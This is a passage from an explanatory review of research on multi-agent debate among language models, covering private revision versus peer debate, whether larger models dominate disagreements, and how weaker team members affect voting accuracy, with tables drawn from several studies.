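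Private revision was less accurate than peer debate in all 12 settings tested, by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Ten settings used MMLU-Pro and two used SuperGPQA, another broad exam-style test, with 2,000 questions in each setting. Private revision turned fewer right majorities into wrong ones in every setting, but it also produced fewer corrections and left more panels tied.

Much of the gap depends on those ties. With Gemma-3-4B, private revision turned fewer right majorities wrong than peer debate did (a drop equal to 2.8% of all questions), but it turned more of them into ties (a rise of 2.5%). Private revision trailed debate by 3.3 points when ties counted as wrong. It led by 0.4 points when ties that included the right answer earned partial credit, half for a two-way tie and a third for a three-way tie. Across the 12 settings, partial credit left debate between 1.6 points ahead and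 0.4 behind. Peers therefore mislead some panels but help others reach a right answer, and a good part of their measured benefit comes from getting three agents to agree on any answer.

A neutral request to review its own work did no more for an agent working alone than the debate prompt, which might have handicapped it by referring to other experts whose answers never appear. With the neutral wording, private revision still trailed debate by about 2.5 points for both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, when ties counted as wrong. For the reasoning models, private revision produced fewer correct verdicts than debate in all 11 runs, though the gap was clearly distinguishable from zero in only seven.

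### Ten copies and two revisions

Bertalanič and Fortuna reached the opposite conclusion about private revision in *The Cost of Consensus*, which they presented at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026. They used teams of ten copies. Each copy answers once and then revises twice, which the paper counts as three rounds. In a debate, each copy reads all nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of each one's reasoning before it revises. In isolated self-correction, it gets the same revision prompt and its own previous answer but nothing from peers. In a further control, it reads reasoning about unrelated problems.

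The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school maths problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Each entry averages three runs. All entries use 100 questions except Qwen's on GSM-Hard, which uses 1,017.

| Test and model | Single agent | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
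|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, and unrelated reasoning beat it in five of six. Debate would have looked successful if it had been compared only with a single agent. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debates more than doubled the single agent's score, but so did its self-correction. At least one of the ten initial answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. The gain beyond that came from trying again, perhaps because the opening prompt allowed only four lines of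 working.

The size of debate's disadvantage varies widely. It is by far the largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time in the last round. In 100 of 300 cases, Ministral's self-correction succeeded and its debate failed, and 56 of those debates had started with a right majority. No properly scored panel in Li and colleagues' study had verdict collapses on a similar scale. Elsewhere the gaps are between 1.7 and 6.0 points, and some rest on little data. Qwen's three debate runs on MMLU-Hard scored 63%, 65% and 54%, so one poor run produced much of its six-point deficit. Both of Llama's differences could be due to chance.

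Short output limits distorted results here as well. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited Ministral to 350 tokens per response on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of its final debate responses ended before reaching an answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

### Does the larger model conform more?

In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, using 100 problems and three runs.

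| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single agent | 25.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy after debate | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy after self-correction | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Agents matching the most common peer answer | 73.4% | 95.4% |
| Right answers abandoned in the last round | 6.9% | 0.0% |

The paper calls the matching rate "modal sycophancy" and concludes that larger models may be more prone to conform. This need not contradict the finding that more accurate models tend to collapse less, because the two studies measure different things. As defined for the paper's reasoning-model and mixed-team tests, the matching rate counts every agent whose answer agrees with the most common peer answer, even if the agent has held that answer from the start. Ten copies that independently reach the same right answer would score 100%.

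The results are consistent with a measure that only counts matches with the most common peer answer, although the main text describes it as agents abandoning their own reasoning. On MMLU-Hard, agents that read reasoning about unrelated questions "conformed" to it about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance with four options. In another test, copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B changed their answers in only 2% to 6% of cases per round, yet 94% to 97% of them matched the most common peer answer. The 95.4% is therefore an upper limit on how many of the 32B agents conformed, and the true figure could be far lower.

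A model can therefore have both a high matching rate and a low collapse rate, and one that answers more consistently would tend to. Debate still appears to have harmed the larger model. After debate, at least one 32B agent had the right answer on 59.9% of problems, compared with 70.0% after self-correction. Reading peers' responses evidently narrowed the range of answers, and either eliminated some right ones or kept agents from finding them. The larger model's 0.0% covers only the last round, after the agents had read one another's responses once, and most of the collapses Li and colleagues recorded began in that first exchange. Bertalanič and Fortuna don't report how many right initial majorities the 32B teams lost, so we can't tell from this experiment whether size protects against collapse.

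### Why private revision wins in one study and loses in the other

Findings still conflict on whether agents do better alone, partly because of differences in scoring. The three-agent panels often ended in ties, which counted against private revision, while the ten-agent teams broke ties by adding up the agents' stated confidence. When ties earn partial credit, debate's advantage in Li and colleagues' panels mostly falls below one point.

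Temperature matters too. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their main tests at 0.4, lower than any setting in the three-agent panels. When they raised it to 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, self-correction on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below debate at 61.7%, though that gap is well within chance. On GSM-Hard, self-correction still led by 1.4 points.

Both studies compared debate with private revision for only one model in common, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, and their results for it broadly agree. Li and colleagues found that debate got 8 more questions right per 1,000 on MMLU-Pro, too few to rule out chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate scored higher on MMLU-Hard (90% to 87%) but lower on GSM-Hard (72.0% to 73.6%). Much of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from their choice of models and tasks, with Ministral's arithmetic results as the extreme case.

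The number of peers that each agent reads is a less likely cause. When Qwen2.5-7B agents saw two peers, as they would in a three-agent panel, instead of nine, debate still trailed self-correction by 1.3 points on GSM-Hard and 6.0 on MMLU-Hard. But all ten agents still voted, and neither study varied the number of voters. Independent errors cancel better among ten voters than among three, so a larger team can lose more accuracy when its members start to copy one another.

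## Does the larger model get its way?

To find out whether size wins arguments, researchers pair unequal models and record which one gives way.

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, introduced a measure called dominance, the share of disagreements in which the other side gives way. Two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their choices. If they disagree, they take turns reading the arguments so far and either defending their answer or giving way. The debate ends when the models agree or after six turns, and a vote over all the arguments settles any remaining disagreement.

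The table covers two tests, e-CARE, which is about causes and effects, and PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. Each question has two options. Davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model, and LLaMA is the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model.

| Pair, stronger model first | Test | Stronger model's dominance | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
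| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 53.69% | 81.53% | 79.69% | 83.74% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 53.04% | 80.74% | 76.88% | 84.60% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | e-CARE | 92.36% | 85.96% | 81.53% | 85.96% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | PIQA | 89.40% | 95.21% | 80.74% | 92.71% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | e-CARE | 60.06% | 81.53% | 66.97% | 74.88% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | PIQA | 67.92% | 80.74% | 70.51% | 75.84% |

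ChatGPT and Davinci-003 each won about half of their disagreements, while GPT-4 won about nine in ten against ChatGPT. But models with a larger lead in accuracy did not always win more often. On e-CARE, ChatGPT was almost 15 points more accurate than LLaMA but won only 60% of their disagreements, while GPT-4 was about 4 points more accurate than ChatGPT and won 92%. Xiong and colleagues call LLaMA a bad debater. It mostly just repeated that its option was more plausible, and they think this repetition made ChatGPT waver.

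Xiong and colleagues did not break dominance down by which model was right, but their accuracy figures allow a partial check. They report how often both models in a pair were right, and because the questions have two options, exactly one model is right in every disagreement. On PIQA, GPT-4 was right in about 90% of its disagreements with ChatGPT, so its 89% dominance is no more than its accuracy would justify. On e-CARE, it was right in only 67% of them but won 92%, so it must have won at least three quarters of the disagreements in which ChatGPT was right.

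The same figures show that debate correctly settled 68% of the disagreements between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 on e-CARE and 78% on PIQA, which is why that pair did better than either model alone even though neither dominated. For ChatGPT and LLaMA, the shares were 52% and 51%, about the same as chance.

OpenAI had not published parameter counts for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so these results show the effect of a gap in capability and can't be attributed to size. GPT-4's share fell to 53% on e-CARE and 60% on PIQA when it debated ChatGPT and Davinci-003 together, though an even split among three would be 33%.

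### One exchange with a dissenting peer

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested models whose parameter counts are public: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, and gpt-oss-20b. The models labelled short texts as sarcastic or literal, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and judged whether statements were positive or negative. The three datasets contain 238,682 items in total.

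Each model first labels an item ten times on its own, with a short explanation each time. The researchers then show the listener one of its own answers and an opposing answer from the speaker, both with explanations, and ask it to decide again. They do this ten times and measure how much more often the listener chooses the speaker's label than it did alone.

Suppose a listener never labels a text "sarcastic" when working alone, but does so in eight of ten runs after reading the speaker's argument. The influence score for that text is 0.8. If a listener working alone gives both labels, say "sarcastic" in six runs and "literal" in four, the researchers can test arguments for each. These can raise the share of "sarcastic" by at most 0.4 and the share of "literal" by at most 0.6, so the combined score still can't exceed 1. A separate backfiring score, from 0 to −1, measures shifts away from the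 speaker's label.

Influence was strong, with most scores above 0.5. The next table shows how much each listener was influenced, on average, by the other three models in the table.

| Listener | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

How readily a model gave way didn't follow its size. The 27-billion-parameter model gave way most on every task, and gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters, gave way least on sarcasm. Susceptibility also depends on the task, since gpt-oss-20b hardly gave way on sarcasm but did so a good deal on sentiment.

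Laustsen and colleagues found that scores depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. Across models and tasks, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 when grouped by listener and 0.10 when grouped by speaker. A model that is easily persuaded can still be persuasive. Gemma-27B, for example, gave way more than any other large model but scored consistently high as a speaker.

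### Large and small models from the same family

To isolate the effect of size, Laustsen and colleagues paired the large and small models within each family. Averaged over all pairings, the larger models were more persuasive, but most of that lead came from large models debating copies of themselves. In mixed-size pairs, the larger models had no systematic advantage. The small Gemma and Llama models did about as well as the large ones or better, while the small Qwen model had little influence on the large one.

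The Qwen exception depends partly on how the researchers average. They sort disagreements into seven types, according to whether each model always gives one label, always gives the other, or gives both. They weight these types equally, even if one is hundreds of times more common than another. The last two columns below instead weight each type by its number of items, which the researchers capped at 7,000.

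| Pair and task | Large on small, equal weights | Small on large, equal weights | Large on small, by frequency | Small on large, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sarcasm | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, commonsense | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, sarcasm | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, commonsense | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
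| Gemma, sentiment | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

When the results are weighted by frequency, the large Qwen model keeps a clear advantage only on sentiment. On sarcasm, Qwen-7B gave the same label to 98% of the texts in every run, so it was usually defending that label against the large model, and it rarely changed its answer. The equal-weight average is higher because Qwen-7B was easily persuaded in a few hundred cases where it had chosen the other label or wavered.

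The Gemma results show that a larger model can be easily swayed by a smaller one. On 6,131 sarcasm items, Gemma-27B gave one label in all ten runs and Gemma-4B gave the other in all ten. After one message from Gemma-4B, Gemma-27B switched about 90% of the time. When the labels were reversed, it switched 59% of the time, so its preference for one label also affected how often it switched.

The results for Llama were mixed. When the task was sarcasm, the 8-billion-parameter model had slightly more influence on the 70-billion-parameter model (0.47) than the larger model had on it (0.41). The smaller model also had more influence when the task was sentiment. On commonsense questions, the larger model appears to have had more influence.

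A fair comparison of speakers keeps the listener the same. When Qwen-72B was the listener on the sarcasm task, the largest of the four speakers, Llama-70B, had the least influence, at 0.13. Qwen-7B scored 0.16, and Gemma-27B and gpt-oss-20b both scored above 0.5.

### Asymmetry without a size gap

Qwen-72B and Llama-70B are almost the same size, but Qwen influenced Llama much more than Llama influenced Qwen. Their influence scores were 0.53 and 0.13 respectively on sarcasm, and about 0.71 and 0.32 on sentiment. Laustsen and colleagues used this pair on the sarcasm task to look for the cause of the asymmetry.

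| What the listener sees | Influence on Qwen-72B | Influence on Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers with explanations | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Only the speaker's answer and explanation | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Both answers without explanations | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Qwen resisted only when the prompt contained its own earlier answer and the explanations. Without either of these, it gave way more than Llama. Its resistance therefore came largely from the prompt's text, and changing the debate format could remove it. The speaker's temperature made almost no difference, with scores changing by at most 0.01 between settings of 0.2 and 1.2.

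The quality of the explanations seems to matter as well. In another test, with Llama-70B and gpt-oss-20b, the researchers swapped the two sides, so that the listener saw its own answer and explanation as the peer's, and the peer's as its own. The influence score for Llama fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and for gpt-oss-20b it rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, whichever side it appeared on. Its explanations averaged 23 words, while Llama's averaged 7 and often gave a label without a reason.

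gpt-oss-20b's response to itself fits this explanation. On sarcasm items that it labeled both ways when alone, a copy of itself had an influence of 0.67, while the three other large models scored between 0.14 and 0.21. However, the swap moved each label together with its explanation and doesn't separate length from quality.

### Does disagreement backfire?

Some listeners moved away from the speaker's label, and Laustsen and colleagues put the average likelihood of this backfire at about 15% on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment. For some pairs it rose above 40%. Qwen-72B had the strongest backfires on all three tasks. Within model families, small speakers tended to provoke stronger backfires than large ones, and the researchers suggest that a poor explanation may lead a listener to keep its own label.

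A simpler explanation is that the listener may just be repeating the answer in its prompt, which the scoring can count as a backfire. This can happen only if the listener gives both labels across runs when it answers alone. Suppose it says "sarcastic" in six runs out of ten, and the researchers show it one of its "literal" answers next to an argument for "sarcastic". If it repeats that answer every time, its rate of "sarcastic" falls from 0.6 to 0. This counts as a strong backfire, even though the speaker's argument may have had no effect.

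The test that removed the listener's earlier answer supports this reading. Qwen's backfiring score in response to Llama went from −0.58 to −0.03. No sensitivity test showed a listener its own answer without a peer's, as Li and colleagues did with private revision, so the tests can't distinguish a reaction against the speaker from simple repetition.

### Consistent models are not harder to move

Du and colleagues had the impression that agents were hard to persuade when copies of the same model all gave the same answer. In contrast, Laustsen and colleagues found that models that answered more consistently on their own tended to give way more (the rank correlation between answer certainty and susceptibility was +0.61, *p* = 0.036).

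Gemma-27B was the most susceptible listener, even though it gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm items. The least susceptible was gpt-oss-20b, which was also the least consistent model and gave both labels to 58% of the sarcasm items. The counting theory allows for this because two agents can be equally consistent when answering alone and still differ in how much a new answer influences them.

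Consistent answers may also reflect habit more than judgement. Gemma-27B gave one label to 92% of the sarcasm items in every run, although human annotators had split them almost evenly. A model that labels nearly everything the same way looks certain, but it may have little basis for defending any particular answer. The correlation also seems to rest on only twelve points, from four models on three tasks, and points from the same model aren't independent. This is enough to show that answer certainty is a poor guide to resistance, but not that certainty makes models easier to persuade.

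### Four sizes of Qwen

Roy's (2025) master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, compared more sizes within one family. Nine models, including Qwen1.5 with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, played invented people such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher. One model wrote a persuasive paragraph about a propaganda statement, and another reported its belief in the statement before and after reading the paragraph. Roy measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

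When Qwen models tried to persuade one another, the listener's size mattered much more than the speaker's. Susceptibility peaked at 7 billion parameters and fell almost to zero at 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model had a susceptibility score of 0.14 when it listened to a copy of itself, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.01. Larger speakers were little more persuasive than smaller ones, and the 14-billion-parameter speaker was slightly less persuasive than the 1.8-billion one when the listener was the smallest model. Roy suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model could follow a complex argument but lacked the stable beliefs to resist it.

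That explanation doesn't extend to the other families. Across all speakers, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen ranked only fourth in resistance, behind two 8-billion-parameter models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. The wider comparison does support Laustsen and colleagues' view that the listener is important. Average scores ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25 depending on the listener, while the most persuasive speaker averaged about 0.15, roughly 26% above the weakest.

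The thesis is weaker evidence about debate, because the listener read only one paragraph and didn't necessarily disagree with it. The divergence also measures how far the listener's beliefs moved but not in which direction, so a listener whose beliefs moved away from the argument could score as high as one whose beliefs moved toward it.

### Moral disagreements

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives a case in which a model can change its answer without giving way to its opponent. The models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, choosing among five verdicts over at most four rounds. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each debated GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with both models revising their verdicts at the same time.

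The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model. Yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model often changed its verdict without settling on its opponent's, so counting revisions would overstate how compliant it was. The results can't show which size would win, because the two Llamas did not debate each other, or whether that size should win, because the dilemmas have no correct answers.

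In the same study, one model almost always prevailed over another that Sachdeva and van Nuenen consider similar in capability. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed but later agreed in about 290 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of them, so it got its way in at least 284, or 98%. This result is more lopsided than GPT-4's against ChatGPT.

GPT-4.1 was much less firm when the models spoke in turn. Its debates with Claude ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. When both answered independently, they agreed on 66% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 therefore often adopted Claude's verdict when it answered second, but kept its own verdict once it had given one. Speaking order can determine which model appears dominant.

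### Why the early and recent results differ

GPT-4 can have dominated ChatGPT even if size gives no systematic advantage. Xiong and colleagues compared models of different capability, while Laustsen and colleagues compared models with different parameter counts. GPT-4 was right in nine out of ten of its disagreements with ChatGPT on PIQA, so ChatGPT would have given way about that often if it had responded only to good reasons. A model with ten times as many parameters as its peer may have no such advantage at judging sarcasm in a short text, a task that human annotators also find hard.

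The number of exchanges also changes the result. An influence score describes a single exchange, while Xiong and colleagues let the models continue for up to six turns, so a small difference in firmness could affect the outcome at several points. If Llama-70B and Qwen-72B gave way at each turn with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.13, their influence scores on sarcasm, Qwen would win about 90% of the disagreements they settled when Llama responded first, and about 78% when Qwen did. Two models of nearly equal size could thus produce a dominance score as high as GPT-4's.

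When Xiong and colleagues paired unequal models, the weaker one always went first and so had the first chance to give way. They reversed the order only for closely matched pairs. They also ended each opponent's argument with the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?", which may have encouraged the less firm model to yield. The procedure could therefore explain part of GPT-4's lead, but probably not all of it, since LLaMA also went first against ChatGPT and gave way far less.

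Neither study reports how often the larger or stronger model prevailed when it was right and how often it prevailed when it was wrong. The accuracy of a mixed pair depends on both rates. Laustsen and colleagues compare performance before and after the exchange using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Small listeners gained more from large speakers than large listeners gained from small ones. Across all pairs, the exchange helped most on sarcasm and generally lowered performance on sentiment, the easiest task, where listeners had more correct answers to lose.

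## Does adding a weaker model make the verdict less accurate?

A weaker model sometimes wins arguments that it should lose, as LLaMA did against ChatGPT, so adding one to a group may make the verdict less accurate. Researchers measure the effect against three baselines. The first is the members' average accuracy, which a user could expect from picking one of the models at random. The second is the best member's accuracy, which the user would get by running only that model. The third is the accuracy of a vote on the initial answers, without debate.

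A weaker model can lower accuracy before any debate takes place. Suppose a strong model with accuracy *a* votes with two weaker models of accuracy *b* on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

*a*[1 − (1 − *b*)²] + (1 − *a*)*b*².

If a strong model and two equally accurate weaker models make independent errors, their majority vote is more accurate than the strong model alone only when each weaker model's odds of being right exceed the square root of the strong model's odds. A strong model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so each weaker model needs odds above 3 to 1, which means accuracy above 75%. If the weaker models are right only 60% of the time, the vote is right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points below the strong model alone. One weak model voting with two copies of a strong one does less harm, because its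 vote matters only when the copies disagree.

### GPT, Llama and Mistral in teams of three

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after debate in teams made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current models. "Weaker" here means less accurate, not smaller, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, and Llama and Mistral are about equally large.

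The teams answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The agents gave initial answers, then revised them over two rounds using a prompt modelled on Du and colleagues'. Each score is an average over five random seeds, with 100 questions per task. The team rows give the accuracy of the vote before and after debate.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
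|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Llama alone | 57.0% | 55.6% | 76.4% |
| Mistral alone | 41.6% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
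| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 GPT, 1 Llama, 1 Mistral | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

The mixed teams were less accurate after debate in 15 of 21 comparisons and more accurate in six. A team of two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every task, even though the stronger model was in the majority. A team of one GPT and two Llamas gained 4.4 points on GSM8K despite having more of the weaker model.

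Many of these changes are small compared with their standard errors, which are mostly between 1 and 4 points. If the errors before and after debate are treated as independent, six of the 21 changes are more than twice their combined standard error. Four are losses, all in teams with a Mistral. Two Llamas and a Mistral lost accuracy on both MMLU and GSM8K, and teams of two Mistrals with either one GPT or one Llama lost accuracy on MMLU. The other two are gains on GSM8K, by one GPT with two Llamas and by the team with one of each model. A paired analysis of the same questions would be more precise but would need the individual answers.

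No single drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA passes that test, but all ten teams did worse after debating. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, although the teams share models, so their results are not independent. The task may also make it easy to argue for a wrong answer. One question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart".

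Three Mistrals scored 24.4% on MMLU after debate, about the score expected from random guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that part of the loss came from answers in a format the scoring program could not read, as happened with Ministral in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests.

### The same debates against three baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. The averages below weight each model by its number of copies in the team.

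| Team and task | Average member | Best member | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama, GSM8K | 82.0% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral, GSM8K | 62.3% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| 1 GPT, 1 Llama, 1 Mistral, MMLU | 57.4% | 82.6% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral, MMLU | 41.2% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 28.0% |

One GPT and two Llamas were less accurate than GPT alone when they voted immediately. Debate recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but a user with access to GPT still had no reason to consult the Llamas. Two Llamas and a Mistral did better than a single Llama when they voted immediately, but debating first eliminated that advantage.

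Across all 21 comparisons, the mixed teams' verdicts after debate beat the average member 18 times, a vote without debate six times and the best member once. In that one case, a team of two GPTs and a Llama scored 94.6% on GSM8K against GPT's 93.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The accuracy of the vote without debate also depends on how the program breaks ties. One GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debating, although each Mistral alone was right only about a third of the time. A majority can be right only if at least one Mistral is right, which at those accuracies could happen on at most about 68% of the questions. So the program must often have chosen GPT's answer when all three differed. Counting those ties as wrong would have made the baseline much lower.

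### How much of the loss comes from debate?

Every team had three agents, so Wynn and colleagues tested replacing a stronger model with a weaker one, not adding a weaker one. Comparing three Llamas with two Llamas and a Mistral before and after debate separates the effect of the weaker model's vote from the effect of the discussion. Before debate, the swap lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on CommonsenseQA, 9.8 on MMLU and 5.0 on GSM8K. Debate widened the gap by another 3.6, 4.4 and 3.4 points, respectively.

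More than half of the loss in accuracy therefore came from giving Mistral a vote. Debate added a similar loss on all three tasks, but each estimate is too imprecise to rely on by itself. Debate also lowered the accuracy of three Llamas by between 3.4 and 4.4 points with no weaker model present, so attributing the whole 6.8-point drop on GSM8K to Mistral would overstate its effect.

Replacing one of three GPTs with a weaker model made little difference. After debate, two GPTs and a Llama scored within 1.2 points of three GPTs on every task, and two GPTs and a Mistral scored within 2.4. Replacing two GPTs with Llamas, which gave the weaker model a majority, lowered accuracy by 10.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 14.2 on MMLU. It lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on GSM8K, where the stronger model's answers prevailed in debate.

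### When a right answer stands alone

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. Most agents that started with a wrong answer stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but question difficulty could produce a similar pattern. On a hard question, an agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer, and it may also be less certain of that answer.

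The pattern varied with the model and the task. On GSM8K, GPT and Mistral were much less likely than Llama to abandon right answers. This fits the gain made by one GPT and two Llamas, since a GPT that keeps its right answers gives the Llamas a chance to adopt them. Mistral resisted wrong peers better than Llama even though it was by far the weakest of the three at these problems, so this ability did not follow overall accuracy.

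To test whether agents were favouring agreement over accuracy, the researchers changed the prompt to promise each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise its total. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose.

This result shows that the instruction didn't work, but it is weaker evidence about why agents change their answers. An agent that wants to be right may still adopt a peer's answer if it judges that answer more likely to be correct. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the new prompt dropped the phrase "additional advice", which had made agents keep their own answers longer in Du and colleagues' tests.

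### Small models checking answers

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used much larger samples to test panels of small models. Each model saw a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Three models gave independent verdicts, then debated as peers, criticising one another's reasoning and revising for up to five rounds. The debate stopped once they agreed, and if they never agreed, the majority decided.

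Two panels of different models ran with the standard limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Their scores cover 64,824 solutions from eight datasets.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.55% | 87.81% | 84.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 82.55% | 85.96% | 83.89% |

The panel led by Qwen3-4B scored 3.29 points lower than that model alone. It also scored lower than its second-best member, Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 85.96%. Both panels still beat their average member by about a point. With so many solutions, sampling error can't explain differences of this size.

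Weaker partners may not explain all of the 3.29-point loss. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after debate, 0.77 points below one copy working alone. Replacing two of the copies with weaker models lowered the score by a further 2.52 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the three copies each ran at a different temperature, while the mixed panel ran at temperature zero.

Two panels with a shorter limit of 4,096 tokens differed in only one member. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini scored 85.99% after debating with LLaMA-3.2-3B, but 82.96% with Qwen2.5-3B. In individual tests with the longer limit, Qwen2.5-3B was almost 5 points less accurate than LLaMA-3.2-3B. About 1.2 points of the panel's 3-point drop could reflect a higher rate of unreadable verdicts. Laddha and colleagues exclude these runs from their main comparisons, but both panels had the same limit, so it doesn't explain the difference.

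These results can't show how much the discussion itself hurt the mixed panels, because Laddha and colleagues calculated votes without debate only for panels drawn from their five best judges. The best of those panels scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the strongest single judge, and the worst scored 88.82%. The best judges tended to make the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

In 35% to 40% of debates among copies of Qwen3-4B that began with disagreement, an agent with the correct verdict gave it up after reading incorrect reasoning. The researchers argue that weaker agents make this problem worse in mixed panels, but they don't report how often it happened there. They also caution that the task may be poorly suited to debate, because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to exchange.

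### Teams that know who the expert is

A group might fail because its members don't know which of them to trust, in which case naming the expert should help. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Teams of four models discussed a problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. The verdict was decided by a majority vote on the members' answers after the discussion.

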